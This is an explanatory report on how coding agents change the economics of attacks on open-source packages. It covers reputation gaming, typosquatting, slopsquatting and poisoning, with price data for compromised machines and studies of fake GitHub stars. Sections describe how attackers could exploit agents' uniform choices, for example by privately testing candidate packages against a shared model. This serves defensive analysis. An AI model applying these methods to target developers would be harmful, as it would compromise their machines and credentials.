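# How Mass Adoption of AI Agents Changes Attacker Economics in Open Source

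## How software packages are chosen and what agents change

Open source software is software whose authors publish the source code and let anybody use, change and share it. Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. They build on packages, which are named units of reusable software that a user can install with one command. A package might draw a progress bar, parse dates or query a database. The command downloads the package from a registry, a public index of packages. JavaScript packages come from npm (also the name of the installer program), and Python packages come from PyPI. Almost anyone can open an account on either registry and publish a package under any name that isn't already taken.

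A package's maintainers decide which changes go in and hold the credentials for publishing new versions. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, to run, and those have their own dependencies, so one short command can install dozens of packages that the person typing it has never heard of. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a measurement by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

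Nobody reads that much code before installing it. Developers go by reputation instead, which they judge largely by popularity signals, public counts that they take as evidence of quality or safety. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, any user can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. Registries publish download counts.

Neither number measures safety, and download counts include automated traffic and mistaken installs. In the week from 30 April 2026, daily npm downloads of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. Amplifying's *npm downloads* attributes the jump to automated traffic around a release. The PyPI package sklearn, a deprecated stub, still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who meant to install scikit-learn.

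### Installing a package can run its author's code

Python packages come in two main forms, and installing one of them can run code written by the package's author. A wheel is a renamed zip archive, and according to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*, the installer unpacks it without running any of its code. A source distribution has to be built first, which can involve running the author's script with the user's access to files and passwords. This can happen even when the user asks for a package that is a wheel, if any of its dependencies is a source distribution. An older edition of *Secure installs*, a page in the manual for Python's standard installer, pip, warned that pip by default does not check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it downloads.

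On npm the same thing happened through install scripts, which a package's author can set to run before, during or after installation. For years npm ran them automatically for every dependency, including indirect ones. GitHub, which owns npm, says attackers used these scripts to steal credentials without having to wait for anyone to run the program. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced npm version 12, which runs install scripts only if the user explicitly allows them. A competing installer, pnpm, had made the same change in January 2025, according to registry dates that the technical blogger Robert collected.

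The new default only delays a package author's code, which still runs when a program loads the package. For a person, that may be minutes or days later, which leaves a little time to reconsider or for somebody else to raise the alarm.

### One installation, by a developer and by an agent

A developer who wants a Python program to show a progress bar searches the web and finds several candidate packages, often with an argument about which is better. Each package's page displays its stars, downloads and last release date, so the developer sees this information without looking for it. The developer then types or copies the package's name, reading it at least once, and the finished command is on the screen for a moment before the developer presses enter.

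Bagmar and Saraf credit the brief look a developer takes at an install command before pressing enter with keeping a dangerous habit survivable. Although nobody designed that look as a security check, the developer may notice an unfamiliar registry address or a misspelled package name.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project, runs commands, installs packages and edits code with little supervision. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes its operation as a loop. A program called the harness sends the task to a language model. The model replies with text, which may include a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. The model cannot run anything by itself, so the harness has to enforce any rule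 about permissions.

A developer might give an agent a freshly copied project and tell it to "set up this project". Bagmar and Saraf used a similar instruction in their experiments, telling the agent to read the project files, install all dependencies, and verify the result by importing the main module. The agent opens the README, the project's introductory document, and the file that lists the dependencies. It takes the package names from those files, or from what the model learned in training where the files are incomplete, so it skips the search and sees no competing packages.

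An agent can also install a package without the stars and download counts that a developer might glance at first. The install command doesn't print them, so the model has them only if it requests them separately.

No person needs to read the package's name either. A user watching the screen may not see it, because the usual install command includes only the name of a file that lists the packages. The model does process the package's name as text, and models correct blatant misspellings in nearly every run, but they are far worse at detecting that a package comes from an untrusted source.

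Whether a person can review a command before it runs depends on the harness and its settings. Bagmar and Saraf tested four harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code shows each command and waits for approval, while the command-line versions of Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor run commands immediately if the user has started them in an automatic mode. None of the four checked whether a package name was genuine, a version had known vulnerabilities or the source was trusted.

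Then the agent imports the main module to check the setup. This runs the packages' code, even if it came from a wheel or from an npm package whose install scripts the new default had blocked. The time between installing the code and running it, which might be an afternoon for a person, shrinks to seconds.

People still oversee much of what agents do. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. Of these, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making system changes without approval. People review finished work less consistently. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 agent-made changes that more established public projects had accepted, and found a human reviewer for 44% of them. A reviewer who spots a bad dependency in a proposed change can keep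 it out of the project, but by then the package has already run on the machine where the agent did the work.

Agents also install skills and MCP servers, which developers working without agents had no use for. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Skills have their own registries, such as ClawHub. Because the model follows a skill's text as guidance, a malicious skill doesn't need to contain a program. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The distinction between skills and ordinary packages is becoming less clear. When pnpm installs a package for the whole machine, it can now link agent skills that the user has approved.

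### Four ways to exploit the choice

Reputation gaming means manufacturing the evidence that people or agents rely on, by buying stars, inflating download counts or building up a contributor's good name under false pretences. Typosquatting means publishing a malicious package under a name easily confused with a real one. Slopsquatting means registering a made-up package name that appears in language models' output, so that whoever follows the suggestion installs the attacker's code. Poisoning means putting malicious code into a package that people already use, usually through a stolen account or a compromised build system.

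These four attacks exploit different parts of the installation process just described. Typosquatting works only if whoever installs the package misses a wrong letter or hyphen. Poisoning works even when the name is exactly right, and it exploits the reputation the package has already earned. Agents may therefore help or hinder the four attacks to different degrees, whatever their effect on an attacker's overall profit.

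### How widespread coding agents are

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects, as of 21 February 2026, for guidance files written for agents and for commits (saved changes) that name an agent as author or co-author. They found such files in 12.08% of projects and agent-marked commits in 11.51% of the rest, so 22.20% of all projects had at least one of these traces. Many projects with agent files have no agent-marked commits, so the upper estimate of 28.66% allows for agents that leave no mark. It assumes that agent commits go unmarked at the same rate in projects without agent files as in projects with them.

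The share has risen quickly. An earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated it at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. By the end of May 2026, Robbes and colleagues had raised their own estimate to between 31.63 and 38.23%.

New projects are far more likely than older ones to use coding agents. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) ran the same analysis in April on 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and estimated adoption at 71.83 to 76.15%, compared with 26.46 to 32.89% for older projects. The sample excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, 100 commits or 5,000 lines of code, and the rest leaned heavily towards software about AI agents, so the estimate probably overstates adoption among new open source projects in general.

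Measures of activity are more recent and less settled. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or reject) in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and treats the share as a minimum. Yet Amplifying found signs of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests it sampled in late November, and in 30.1% of October's public pull requests across 32 programming languages. GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, and its staff can see signals that outsiders cannot. Both would raise its figure, but it is unclear how much of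 the gap they explain.

Surveys also disagree about how many developers use coding agents. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used them at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's April survey puts at least weekly use at 50%. A few weeks of growth can hardly explain a 40-point gap, so the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

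These figures count projects, proposed changes or people. None of them measures what would matter most to an attacker, the share of package installations in which an agent picked the package. They do show that agents already take part in a large share of the work that involves choosing packages.

### Who reads, how alike the readers are, and how fast they act

Agents bring three changes at once: they act quickly, they act uniformly, and they can act on text such as a README. It is easy to blame one change for the effects of another, but they can occur separately. Dependency bots, which propose an update whenever a new version of a package appears, were acting quickly and uniformly before coding agents existed. They account for another 7.4% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's sample, but they follow fixed rules and do not act on a README. Conversely, a single agent whose owner approves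 every command is a new kind of reader for the package but adds little speed.

A model choosing a package takes in different evidence from a person. A star count on a web page influences a developer who sees it, but it can influence a model only if the number is in the model's input or the package's past popularity affected the training data. The model's input also includes the full text of the README, which a hurried developer only skims. An attacker who has been paying for stars might therefore do better to spend the money on the README's wording.

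How similar package choices are depends on how many separate judgements are behind them. Developers differ in what they know and distrust, so a misleading package name fools some of them and not others. Agents may choose more alike, because most come from a handful of products. In JetBrains' survey, 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. Amplifying attributes 83% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code, but that certainly overstates its dominance, because Claude Code signs its work by default and Codex, on a developer's own machine, does not. Agents from the same product can still choose different packages, since users pick different models, settings and instructions.

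An agent's speed matters mainly because of the exposure window, the time between the publication of a malicious package or version and its removal. A developer who updates a week later will often find that the registry has already deleted the bad version, but an agent that installs the newest release within minutes may be among the first to install the malicious code. Code is also merged quickly when no person reviews it. For Devin, Cognition's coding agent, Amplifying measured a median of 20 minutes from opening a pull request to merging it when nobody reviewed the change, and 1.82 hours when somebody did.

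## What an attack costs and what it returns

An attacker who publishes a malicious package pays most of the costs before anyone installs it, and earns only from the machines on which its code runs. Someone who does this for money will go ahead only if the expected income is higher than the costs:

Expected profit = N × q × (1 − D) × V − F

N is the number of install decisions that could go to the attacker's package during its exposure window. An install decision is any occasion when a person or an agent picks a package. q is the chance that they pick the attacker's package. D is the chance that something blocks the malicious code before it runs. V is the average value of one compromised machine to the attacker, minus the cost of turning access into money. F is the fixed cost, which is the same however many machines the package reaches.

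The formula adapts a simpler one from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of developing the attack. Splitting the number of victims into N, q and D makes it easier to see what agents change.

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold rise in N is worth as much to an attacker as a tenfold rise in q or V. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. Multiplication also makes small increases in D valuable to defenders when D is already high. Raising D from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the attacker's income, just as raising it from 0 to 0.5 does.

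The formula doesn't cover attackers who are spies, saboteurs or merely curious, because market prices are a poor guide to what a particular machine is worth to them.

### How the terms apply to the four attacks

| Attack | What N counts | What q depends on | What F mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation gaming | Choices among packages that do the same job | How far stars, downloads or a good name sway the choice | Manufacturing the reputation |
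| Typosquatting | Attempts to install the genuine package | How often the wrong name gets through unnoticed | Writing the malicious code |
| Slopsquatting | Tasks in which a model might invent a name | How often it invents this particular name | Querying models to find names |
| Poisoning | Installs and updates of the hijacked package | How many of them take the newest version | Stealing an account or breaking into a build system |

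N grows with the length of the exposure window. If a registry removes a package after one hour instead of ten, N falls by about 90%. Agents can raise N by making more install decisions and making them sooner. D covers only the installs that happen before removal, so that the formula doesn't count the registry's work twice.

A block has usually had to come before installation to count towards D. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) analysed records of 16,272 malicious packages collected through 2025. Of the packages whose records gave a trigger, about 95.8% ran their malicious code on installation. Those records predate npm's new default of blocking install scripts, and attackers will probably respond by making their code run when a program loads the package.

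Automatic scanners raise D, but malicious packages are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, many of which also open network connections and start other programs. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that both kinds call the same operating system functions, so a scanner has to infer what the code is for. A stricter scanner will catch more malware but also block more legitimate installs, so the achievable D depends partly on how many false alarms users will tolerate.

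### What a compromised machine is worth

Criminals sell access to other people's computers, and their prices are the best public evidence for V. They vary enormously.

At the bottom of the range, buyers paid $100 to $180 per thousand machines, or 10 to 18 cents each, to have their software installed, according to 2011 research cited in Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016). Stolen login data costs more. Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) describes a criminal marketplace that sells the passwords, cookies and login sessions from one infected computer as a bundle, typically for around $10 in the first half of 2025. Past prices ranged from $1 to $100.

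Access that lets a buyer break into a company costs still more. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. SANS, a security training organisation, gives about $671 for 2025. But on five criminal forums that Rapid7 followed, sellers asked an average of $113,275 for access to organisations with an average claimed revenue of $3.2 billion. These are asking prices, and the sellers supplied the revenue figures, so the average is a better guide to the top of the market than to a typical sale.

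V is an average, so a few valuable machines can dominate it. If 999 machines are worth $10 each and one is worth $10,000, the average is about $20. Developers' machines may well include more of these outliers than other people's, because they often hold credentials for publishing software. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an outbreak of malicious npm packages in November 2025 exposed developer credentials at the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet, including a key for publishing its browser extension. Trust Wallet said this was the likely cause of a hack in which thieves took about $8.5 million.

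An attack can also have a huge N and a tiny V. In September 2025 an attacker broke into one developer's npm account and poisoned dozens of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The Defiant's *Massive Software Supply-Chain Hack Targeting Crypto Ends with Pennies Stolen* put the proceeds at a few cents. Security Alliance, a security group, counted about five cents of one cryptocurrency and $20 of another asset, according to a statement quoted in TheJH's *all to steal a couple dollars* (2025) on the news site LWN. Two billion downloads a week is about 12 million an hour. Many of those would have fetched older, clean versions, but the attacker still made almost nothing per install.

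Herley explains why breaking into a machine often earns little. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Each accomplice lasts for only one or two transfers, so the thief runs out of accomplices long before running out of passwords.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows the same gap between the price of access and what attackers can earn from it. The median payment in 2025 was $59,565, according to The Record, more than a hundred times the average price of access. But only 28% of victims paid, and the gangs had to find valuable victims, lock their systems and negotiate. Much of the difference presumably compensates the gangs for that work and the risk of arrest.

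Language models could raise V by doing some of this work. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals treat all victims alike because studying each one takes too much labour, and that a model could read through a victim's files to find whatever is worth most. In a test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 with just under 70% precision. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner cost $1.50, so the model would have been worth the extra money only if each additional password was worth more than about 40 cents. These were early 2025 prices, and the cost of running a model of the same quality has tended to fall.

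*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) estimates that a complete run of an automated extortion prototype costs about $0.70, and argues that a cost this low would make smaller victims worth attacking. The estimate covers only computing costs, and doesn't show that small victims would pay or that attackers could collect.

### How many installs an attacker needs

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a large search for invented package names would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model queries. This cost is fixed, and uploading packages is free. If one compromised machine is worth $10, the price of a bundle of stolen login data, the attacker breaks even at about 116 machines.

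Now suppose defences block half of all installs before the code runs, so D = 0.5. The attacker then needs 232 installs. If each install decision has a 1% chance of selecting one of the attacker's packages, that takes 23,200 decisions within the exposure window. The search produces a list of names, so installs of every package the attacker publishes from the list count towards the total.

The value of V matters far more here than any plausible error in the query bill:

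| What the attacker sells | Price | Compromises needed to recover $1,160 |
|---|---|---|
| The right to install software on a machine, 2011 | $0.10 to $0.18 | 6,445 to 11,600 |
| Login data from one computer, 2025 | $10 | 116 |
| Access to a victim, average in 2026 | $439 | 3 |
| Access to a large organisation, average asking price | $113,275 | 1 |

The true F is higher than $1,160 because someone also has to write the malicious code, run the servers that collect the stolen data and find buyers. If this added $5,000, the attacker would need 616 machines at $10 each to break even, which is still very few compared with the number of packages developers install every day. Getting q above zero and keeping the package online long enough is harder.

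### Why attackers prefer attacks that scale

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Spam is scalable, but an email based on research into its recipient is not, because every new target needs more research. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, concludes that an attacker using non-scalable attacks reaches so few people that those targets must be worth much more than average, and the attacker must be able to identify them.

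Picking out worthwhile victims is difficult when they are rare. If one person in 100 is worth attacking, an attacker might have clues good enough that nine in ten of the people they pick are worthwhile victims. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same clues will be right less than 1% of the time.

The registry stores and delivers a malicious package free of charge, so the hundred-thousandth install costs the attacker no more than the first. Victims also find the package themselves. A small publishing fee would be expensive for an attacker who publishes thousands of packages in the hope that some get installed, but it would barely affect one who publishes a single package that reaches thousands of machines.

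However, an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, and Herley notes that it attracts both defenders and rival criminals. The terms of the formula are therefore not independent. A package that gets many installs in its first hour is more likely to be noticed, which shortens the window and raises D for later installs.

An attack can also work in a demonstration and still lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. The trick gets into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Similarly, experiments in which an agent installs a bad package give a value for q under particular conditions, but an attacker also needs the other four terms to work out whether the attack would be profitable.

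Fixed costs have traditionally protected obscure software. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers choose the popular one. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect AI to weaken this protection, because an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt needs only a few successes. In the break-even example, cutting the fixed cost F from $1,160 to $11.60 would cut the number of install decisions needed from 23,200 to 232, which many obscure packages could supply.

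### Independent and identical choosers

So far the calculation has used only averages, which don't show the effect of agents making the same choices. In one example, a package has a 1% chance of being chosen in each of 20,000 install decisions, each machine is worth $10, and nothing is blocked.

If the choosers decide independently, the package gets about Nq = 200 installs. The variance is Nq(1 − q) = 198, which gives a standard deviation of about 14. The attacker earns roughly $2,000, or $840 after paying the $1,160, and has almost no chance of a loss.

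If the choosers are identical, they all make the same choice, so the package gets all 20,000 installs with probability 0.01 and none otherwise. The average is still 200 installs, but the variance is now N²q(1 − q) = 3.96 million and the standard deviation is about 1,990. The attacker loses $1,160 in 99 cases out of 100 and makes $198,840 in the other, so the average profit is still $840.

So uniformity alone doesn't make an attack more profitable on average, and a criminal with a small budget might even prefer the steady $840. But uniformity is much worse for everyone else, because rare disasters that hit all users at once are harder to absorb than frequent small losses.

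Real choosers fall in between. If r is the correlation between any two choosers' decisions, the variance is Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)r], which gives the independent case at r = 0 and the identical case at r = 1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a similar correlation, between AI agents' errors on 50 forecasting questions. It was 0.679 for agents running the same model and 0.396 for agents running different ones. Ten agents were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters if they ran the same model and 2.2 if they ran different ones.

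Choosing a package is a different task, and some of that correlation may reflect questions that were hard for every model. People aren't fully independent either, since they read the same tutorials. Still, the result suggests that switching to another company's model provides less independence than one might hope.

It is also a reason not to rely on a second agent to check the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. A check by such an agent adds much less to D than an independent one would.

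### Testing before publishing

Uniformity does raise the average profit if the attacker can query the same model before publishing anything. Suppose again that each candidate package has a 1% chance of being the one that every agent picks. An attacker who tests candidates privately will need 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 tests on average to find one that agents pick. Churilov's queries cost about 0.54 cents each, so 100 simple queries would cost about 54 cents. Running a complete agent costs more, but even at $1 per run, 100 tests would cost only $100.

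The attacker then publishes only the winner. All 20,000 identical choosers install it, which raises the expected income from $2,000 to $200,000. In general, testing multiplies the income by 1/q. Testing would not raise the income if the choosers were independent, because knowing that one developer likes a package doesn't help predict whether the next one will.

Testing candidates is worthwhile even when choosers are only partly similar. If each chooser has probability q of picking a given candidate, and their choices have correlation r, then the chance that a second chooser picks a candidate the first has picked is q + r(1 − q). When q is 1%, a correlation of 0.4 raises that chance to about 41%, a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 11%, and even a correlation of 0.01 about doubles it. An attacker can improve these odds further by testing promising candidates again.

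Several things keep r well below 1 in practice. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different packages. The attacker can't see users' requests or projects in advance, and a package that agents choose in a simple test may not be chosen in a large existing codebase. Harnesses add their own instructions and restrictions that can change the choice. A new version of the model may also stop choosing a package that the previous version chose.

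Herley describes how operating systems deliberately place the parts of a program at different memory addresses on each machine, so that an attack tailored to one machine doesn't automatically work on the rest. Differences between agents give some of the same protection by accident, but it is weaker because an attacker can discover what most agents do by running more tests.

Defenders can test too, and uniformity also helps them. A company that finds its model recommending a dangerous package can retrain the model or add a rule to the harness, and the fix reaches every user who gets the update, faster than anyone could change the habits of millions of developers. How much testing helps depends on the attack. Defenders can look for package names a model invents before anyone registers them. But they can't examine a persuasive fake package until someone has written it, and then they have to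 recognise it as malicious, which its author already knows. Early testing therefore seems to help defenders most against slopsquatting and attackers most in reputation gaming.

Shared weaknesses may also change which targets attackers choose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who can strike either a component that all agents share or one isolated target. The harm from striking the shared component grows with the number of agents, while the cost of the attack and the expected penalty for being caught stay fixed. Above some number of agents, the attacker always prefers the shared component. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of fixed costs. If spending on defence grows as fast as the number of agents, the shared component might never become the better target.

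### When a signal stops being informative

Everything above takes q as given, but attackers can try to raise it by making a package look trustworthy. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, explains when that works. In Spence's example, employers can't observe ability directly, but if a degree is easier for able people to get, it may be worth the effort only for them, and employers can then treat it as evidence of ability. For a signal to separate honest producers from fakers in this way, its benefit has to outweigh the effort and money that honest producers need to acquire it, but not what fakers would need.

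In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) apply the theory to software. An honest project earns its stars by being useful, which can take years, whereas a faker can buy them for very little. Coming across a few highly starred packages that turn out to be bad is enough to make users suspicious, even if they don't know what stars cost. But people can still be swayed by a number they know is unreliable, and a developer who distrusts stars may still think better of a package with 500 than of one with 5. In Shen and Sood's experiment, bought stars had no detectable effect on downloads.

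Under the profit formula, an attacker should be willing to pay up to N × (1 − D) × V for a signal, multiplied by the increase in q that the signal brings. With 20,000 install decisions, half of all installs blocked and machines worth $10 each, raising q from 1% to 1.1% is worth $100. If agents double the number of install decisions and respond to the signal in the same way, the same increase is worth $200. A signal that was once too expensive to fake can therefore become worth faking even though its price hasn't changed. But if agents never look at the star count, buying stars doesn't raise q and is worth nothing to the attacker.

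## Faking stars and download counts, and whether people follow them

Stars are cheap enough for an attacker to buy some without knowing whether they will work. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven merchants found through a web search in July 2024. They charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star, mostly with a minimum order of 50 or 100, and five promised delivery within a week.

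### Why the counts are easy to inflate

GitHub counts a star from an account opened this morning the same as one from an experienced developer who uses the software. Accounts are free, so someone selling stars can create many and reuse them for each customer. Some GitHub users also trade stars on exchange sites, and companies have offered gifts to people who star their projects. GitHub forbids all of these practices.

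*Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) followed 138 posts about GitHub projects on Hacker News, a technology forum. Projects gained an average of 121 stars within a day of the post and 289 within a week. Buying 289 stars at the merchants' lowest listed price would cost about $29.

Faking downloads costs even less than faking stars, because it requires no accounts. PyPI logs each download with the package's name and version, the time and the program that fetched it. Analysts can filter out known bots, such as programs that copy the whole registry, but downloads by a script that runs the ordinary installer look like a person's. Shen and Sood used such a script to add 481,400 downloads in six days, 100 for each of 4,814 packages, using only some computing time and bandwidth.

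Faked numbers can look odd to anyone who checks the details. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a campaign that spread cryptocurrency-stealing malware through YouTube, GitHub and the software-hosting site SourceForge. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the SourceForge pages displayed 44,485 downloads. Most of these came from Android devices, although the software had no Android version. A visitor who looked only at the total wouldn't have noticed this mismatch.

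### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

He and his colleagues built a program called StarScout to search a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. The program looks for two patterns that star sellers can hardly avoid.

A seller who uses each account once leaves accounts with almost no history. StarScout flags an account if its entire record is a single star, plus at most one other action on the same project on the same day. Many real people also open an account, star one project and never come back, so StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 such stars.

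A seller who reuses accounts has to send many of them to the same projects within the promised delivery time. StarScout therefore searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Accounts are unlikely to overlap this much unless somebody is coordinating them. Facebook has used the same method to find fake likes.

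The search flagged about 6 million stars on 26,254 projects, 4.93 million of them for coordinated starring and 1.06 million for low activity. Not all of these projects had bought stars, since sellers' accounts also seem to star famous projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects that met two conditions. In at least one month, the project had to have more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of its all-time total. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

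Outsiders can't prove that a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues checked StarScout's results indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware network that security researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, about 90% of the 18,617 projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

However, only 14% of the projects flagged for low activity before the extra filtering had disappeared. So some of the 6 million stars probably came from real people who barely used GitHub, and 3.81 million is the safer figure.

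### What the fake stars promoted

Suspected fakes never made up more than about 1% of GitHub's stars in any month. But most buyers are small projects, for which a few dozen stars make a big difference. In July 2024, 3,499 projects had a suspected fake-star campaign, about one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

About 84% of the 18,617 projects were active for less than ten days. The names of the deleted ones often contained words such as "crack", "bot" and "cheat", which suggest pirated software, cryptocurrency tools and game cheats. He and colleagues infer that most of these projects spread malware. They couldn't inspect the deleted files, so they relied on the names and on similar projects that were still online.

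Someone choosing a dependency has less reason for alarm than the headline figure suggests. Only 229 of the 18,617 projects were linked from a package in a registry, but these links are optional, so the true number is probably higher. Those projects had 738 packages, and no other package depended on about 70% of them. The security company Socket, which worked with He and colleagues, added StarScout's results to its product and found a package with a history of suspected fake stars in 283 of two million customer dependency lists, or about one in 7,000. The typical victim probably downloaded and ran a file while looking for a free copy of Photoshop or a cheat for the game Roblox.

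Some of the surviving projects looked legitimate, and many of those were about AI or blockchains. Their owners may have hoped that fake stars would attract real ones. To test whether fake stars have this effect, He and colleagues used a regression model to predict a project's new real stars each month from the real and fake stars it had gained earlier. They estimated that doubling the fake stars gained in one month went with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Doubling the real stars gained in one month went with increases of 29% and 11%. Doubling a project's older fake stars went with about 3% fewer new real stars.

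These are correlations, and He and colleagues note that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and fail to attract users for other reasons. The model also used only 12,738 monthly observations, so thousands of the 18,617 projects are missing from it, and the shortest-lived ones are the most likely to be missing. A boost that fades within two months is a poor investment for a start-up, but it would outlast most malicious projects.

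### Star counts since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the whole of GitHub since then, and outsiders would now find it hard to produce one. The archive that StarScout searched has recorded little except code uploads since mid-2025, according to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*. In 2026 GitHub also stopped showing outsiders which accounts had starred a project, to protect users' privacy. The replacement, described in GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026), gives the dates of stars without the accounts. Outsiders can still use those dates to spot a sudden spike, but not to identify groups of accounts that repeatedly act together.

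Later studies are much smaller. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 popular toolkits for building AI agents, with data up to March 2026. It flagged a star if at least two of three conditions held: the account was at most a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. This method flagged 27.7% of the stars on Langflow and 16.8% on AutoGPT, but less than 5% on 12 of the 15 toolkits.

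Zhang and colleagues don't call the flagged stars fake. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 after demonstrations spread on social media, and a newcomer who joined GitHub just to star it could easily have met two of the conditions. Langflow's stars are harder to explain, because its busiest hour brought only 117 stars and most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. Publicity around a company takeover may have attracted new users, but Zhang and colleagues don't rule out a coordinated campaign.

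Even stars given out of real enthusiasm can be a poor measure of use. AutoGPT has about 9 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, while LangChain, which grew more steadily, has 41.

Attackers with enough GitHub accounts can star their own projects instead of buying stars. According to *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026), the security company JFrog found 1,557 GitHub accounts that had given one another about 340,000 stars to promote 1,559 malicious projects offering game cheats and automation tools. That is about 218 stars per project. Buying that many stars at $0.10 each would have cost about $34,000 in total. GitHub had already deleted about 500 projects from an earlier batch. The attackers had prepared the accounts in advance and uploaded the new batch in 11 hours at the end of November 2026, adding a project roughly every 30 seconds.

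### Two experiments on developers

Researchers who find a star-buying campaign after the fact can't tell how many installs the stars caused, because projects whose owners buy stars differ from the rest in other ways. Shen and Sood avoided this problem by randomly choosing which projects got extra stars.

Shen and Sood started with 622 Python packages that had first appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub project. They chose new packages because developers have more reason to rely on stars when there is no track record to check. From 12 May, their acquaintances starred 100 of the projects. For 25 of those, Shen and Sood also bought 50 stars each from one of the cheapest merchants. By 21 May, the median project with stars only from acquaintances had 19 more stars than the median untreated project. The median project that also had bought stars had 69 more than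 the untreated median.

Shen and Sood then tracked the packages' downloads, excluding those by known bots. They found no significant difference between the treated and untreated packages after a month, or in four more comparisons over the next four months. The treated projects didn't attract additional real stars, and they received no more bug reports or proposed code changes than the untreated ones.

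The second experiment tested download counts. Shen and Sood drew 50,000 packages at random from PyPI and kept the 23,916 that had at least five downloads by people. They assigned 4,814 of these to a treatment group and left the other 19,102 alone. Their script downloaded each treated package 100 times between 3 and 8 June 2023, which raised the median count from about 20 to about 100.

The treated packages did not then gain downloads faster than the others, as they should have if a higher count persuaded people. The gap stayed roughly constant, and the median treated package gained 0.2 fewer downloads a day. Three months later there was still no sign that the extra downloads had attracted more.

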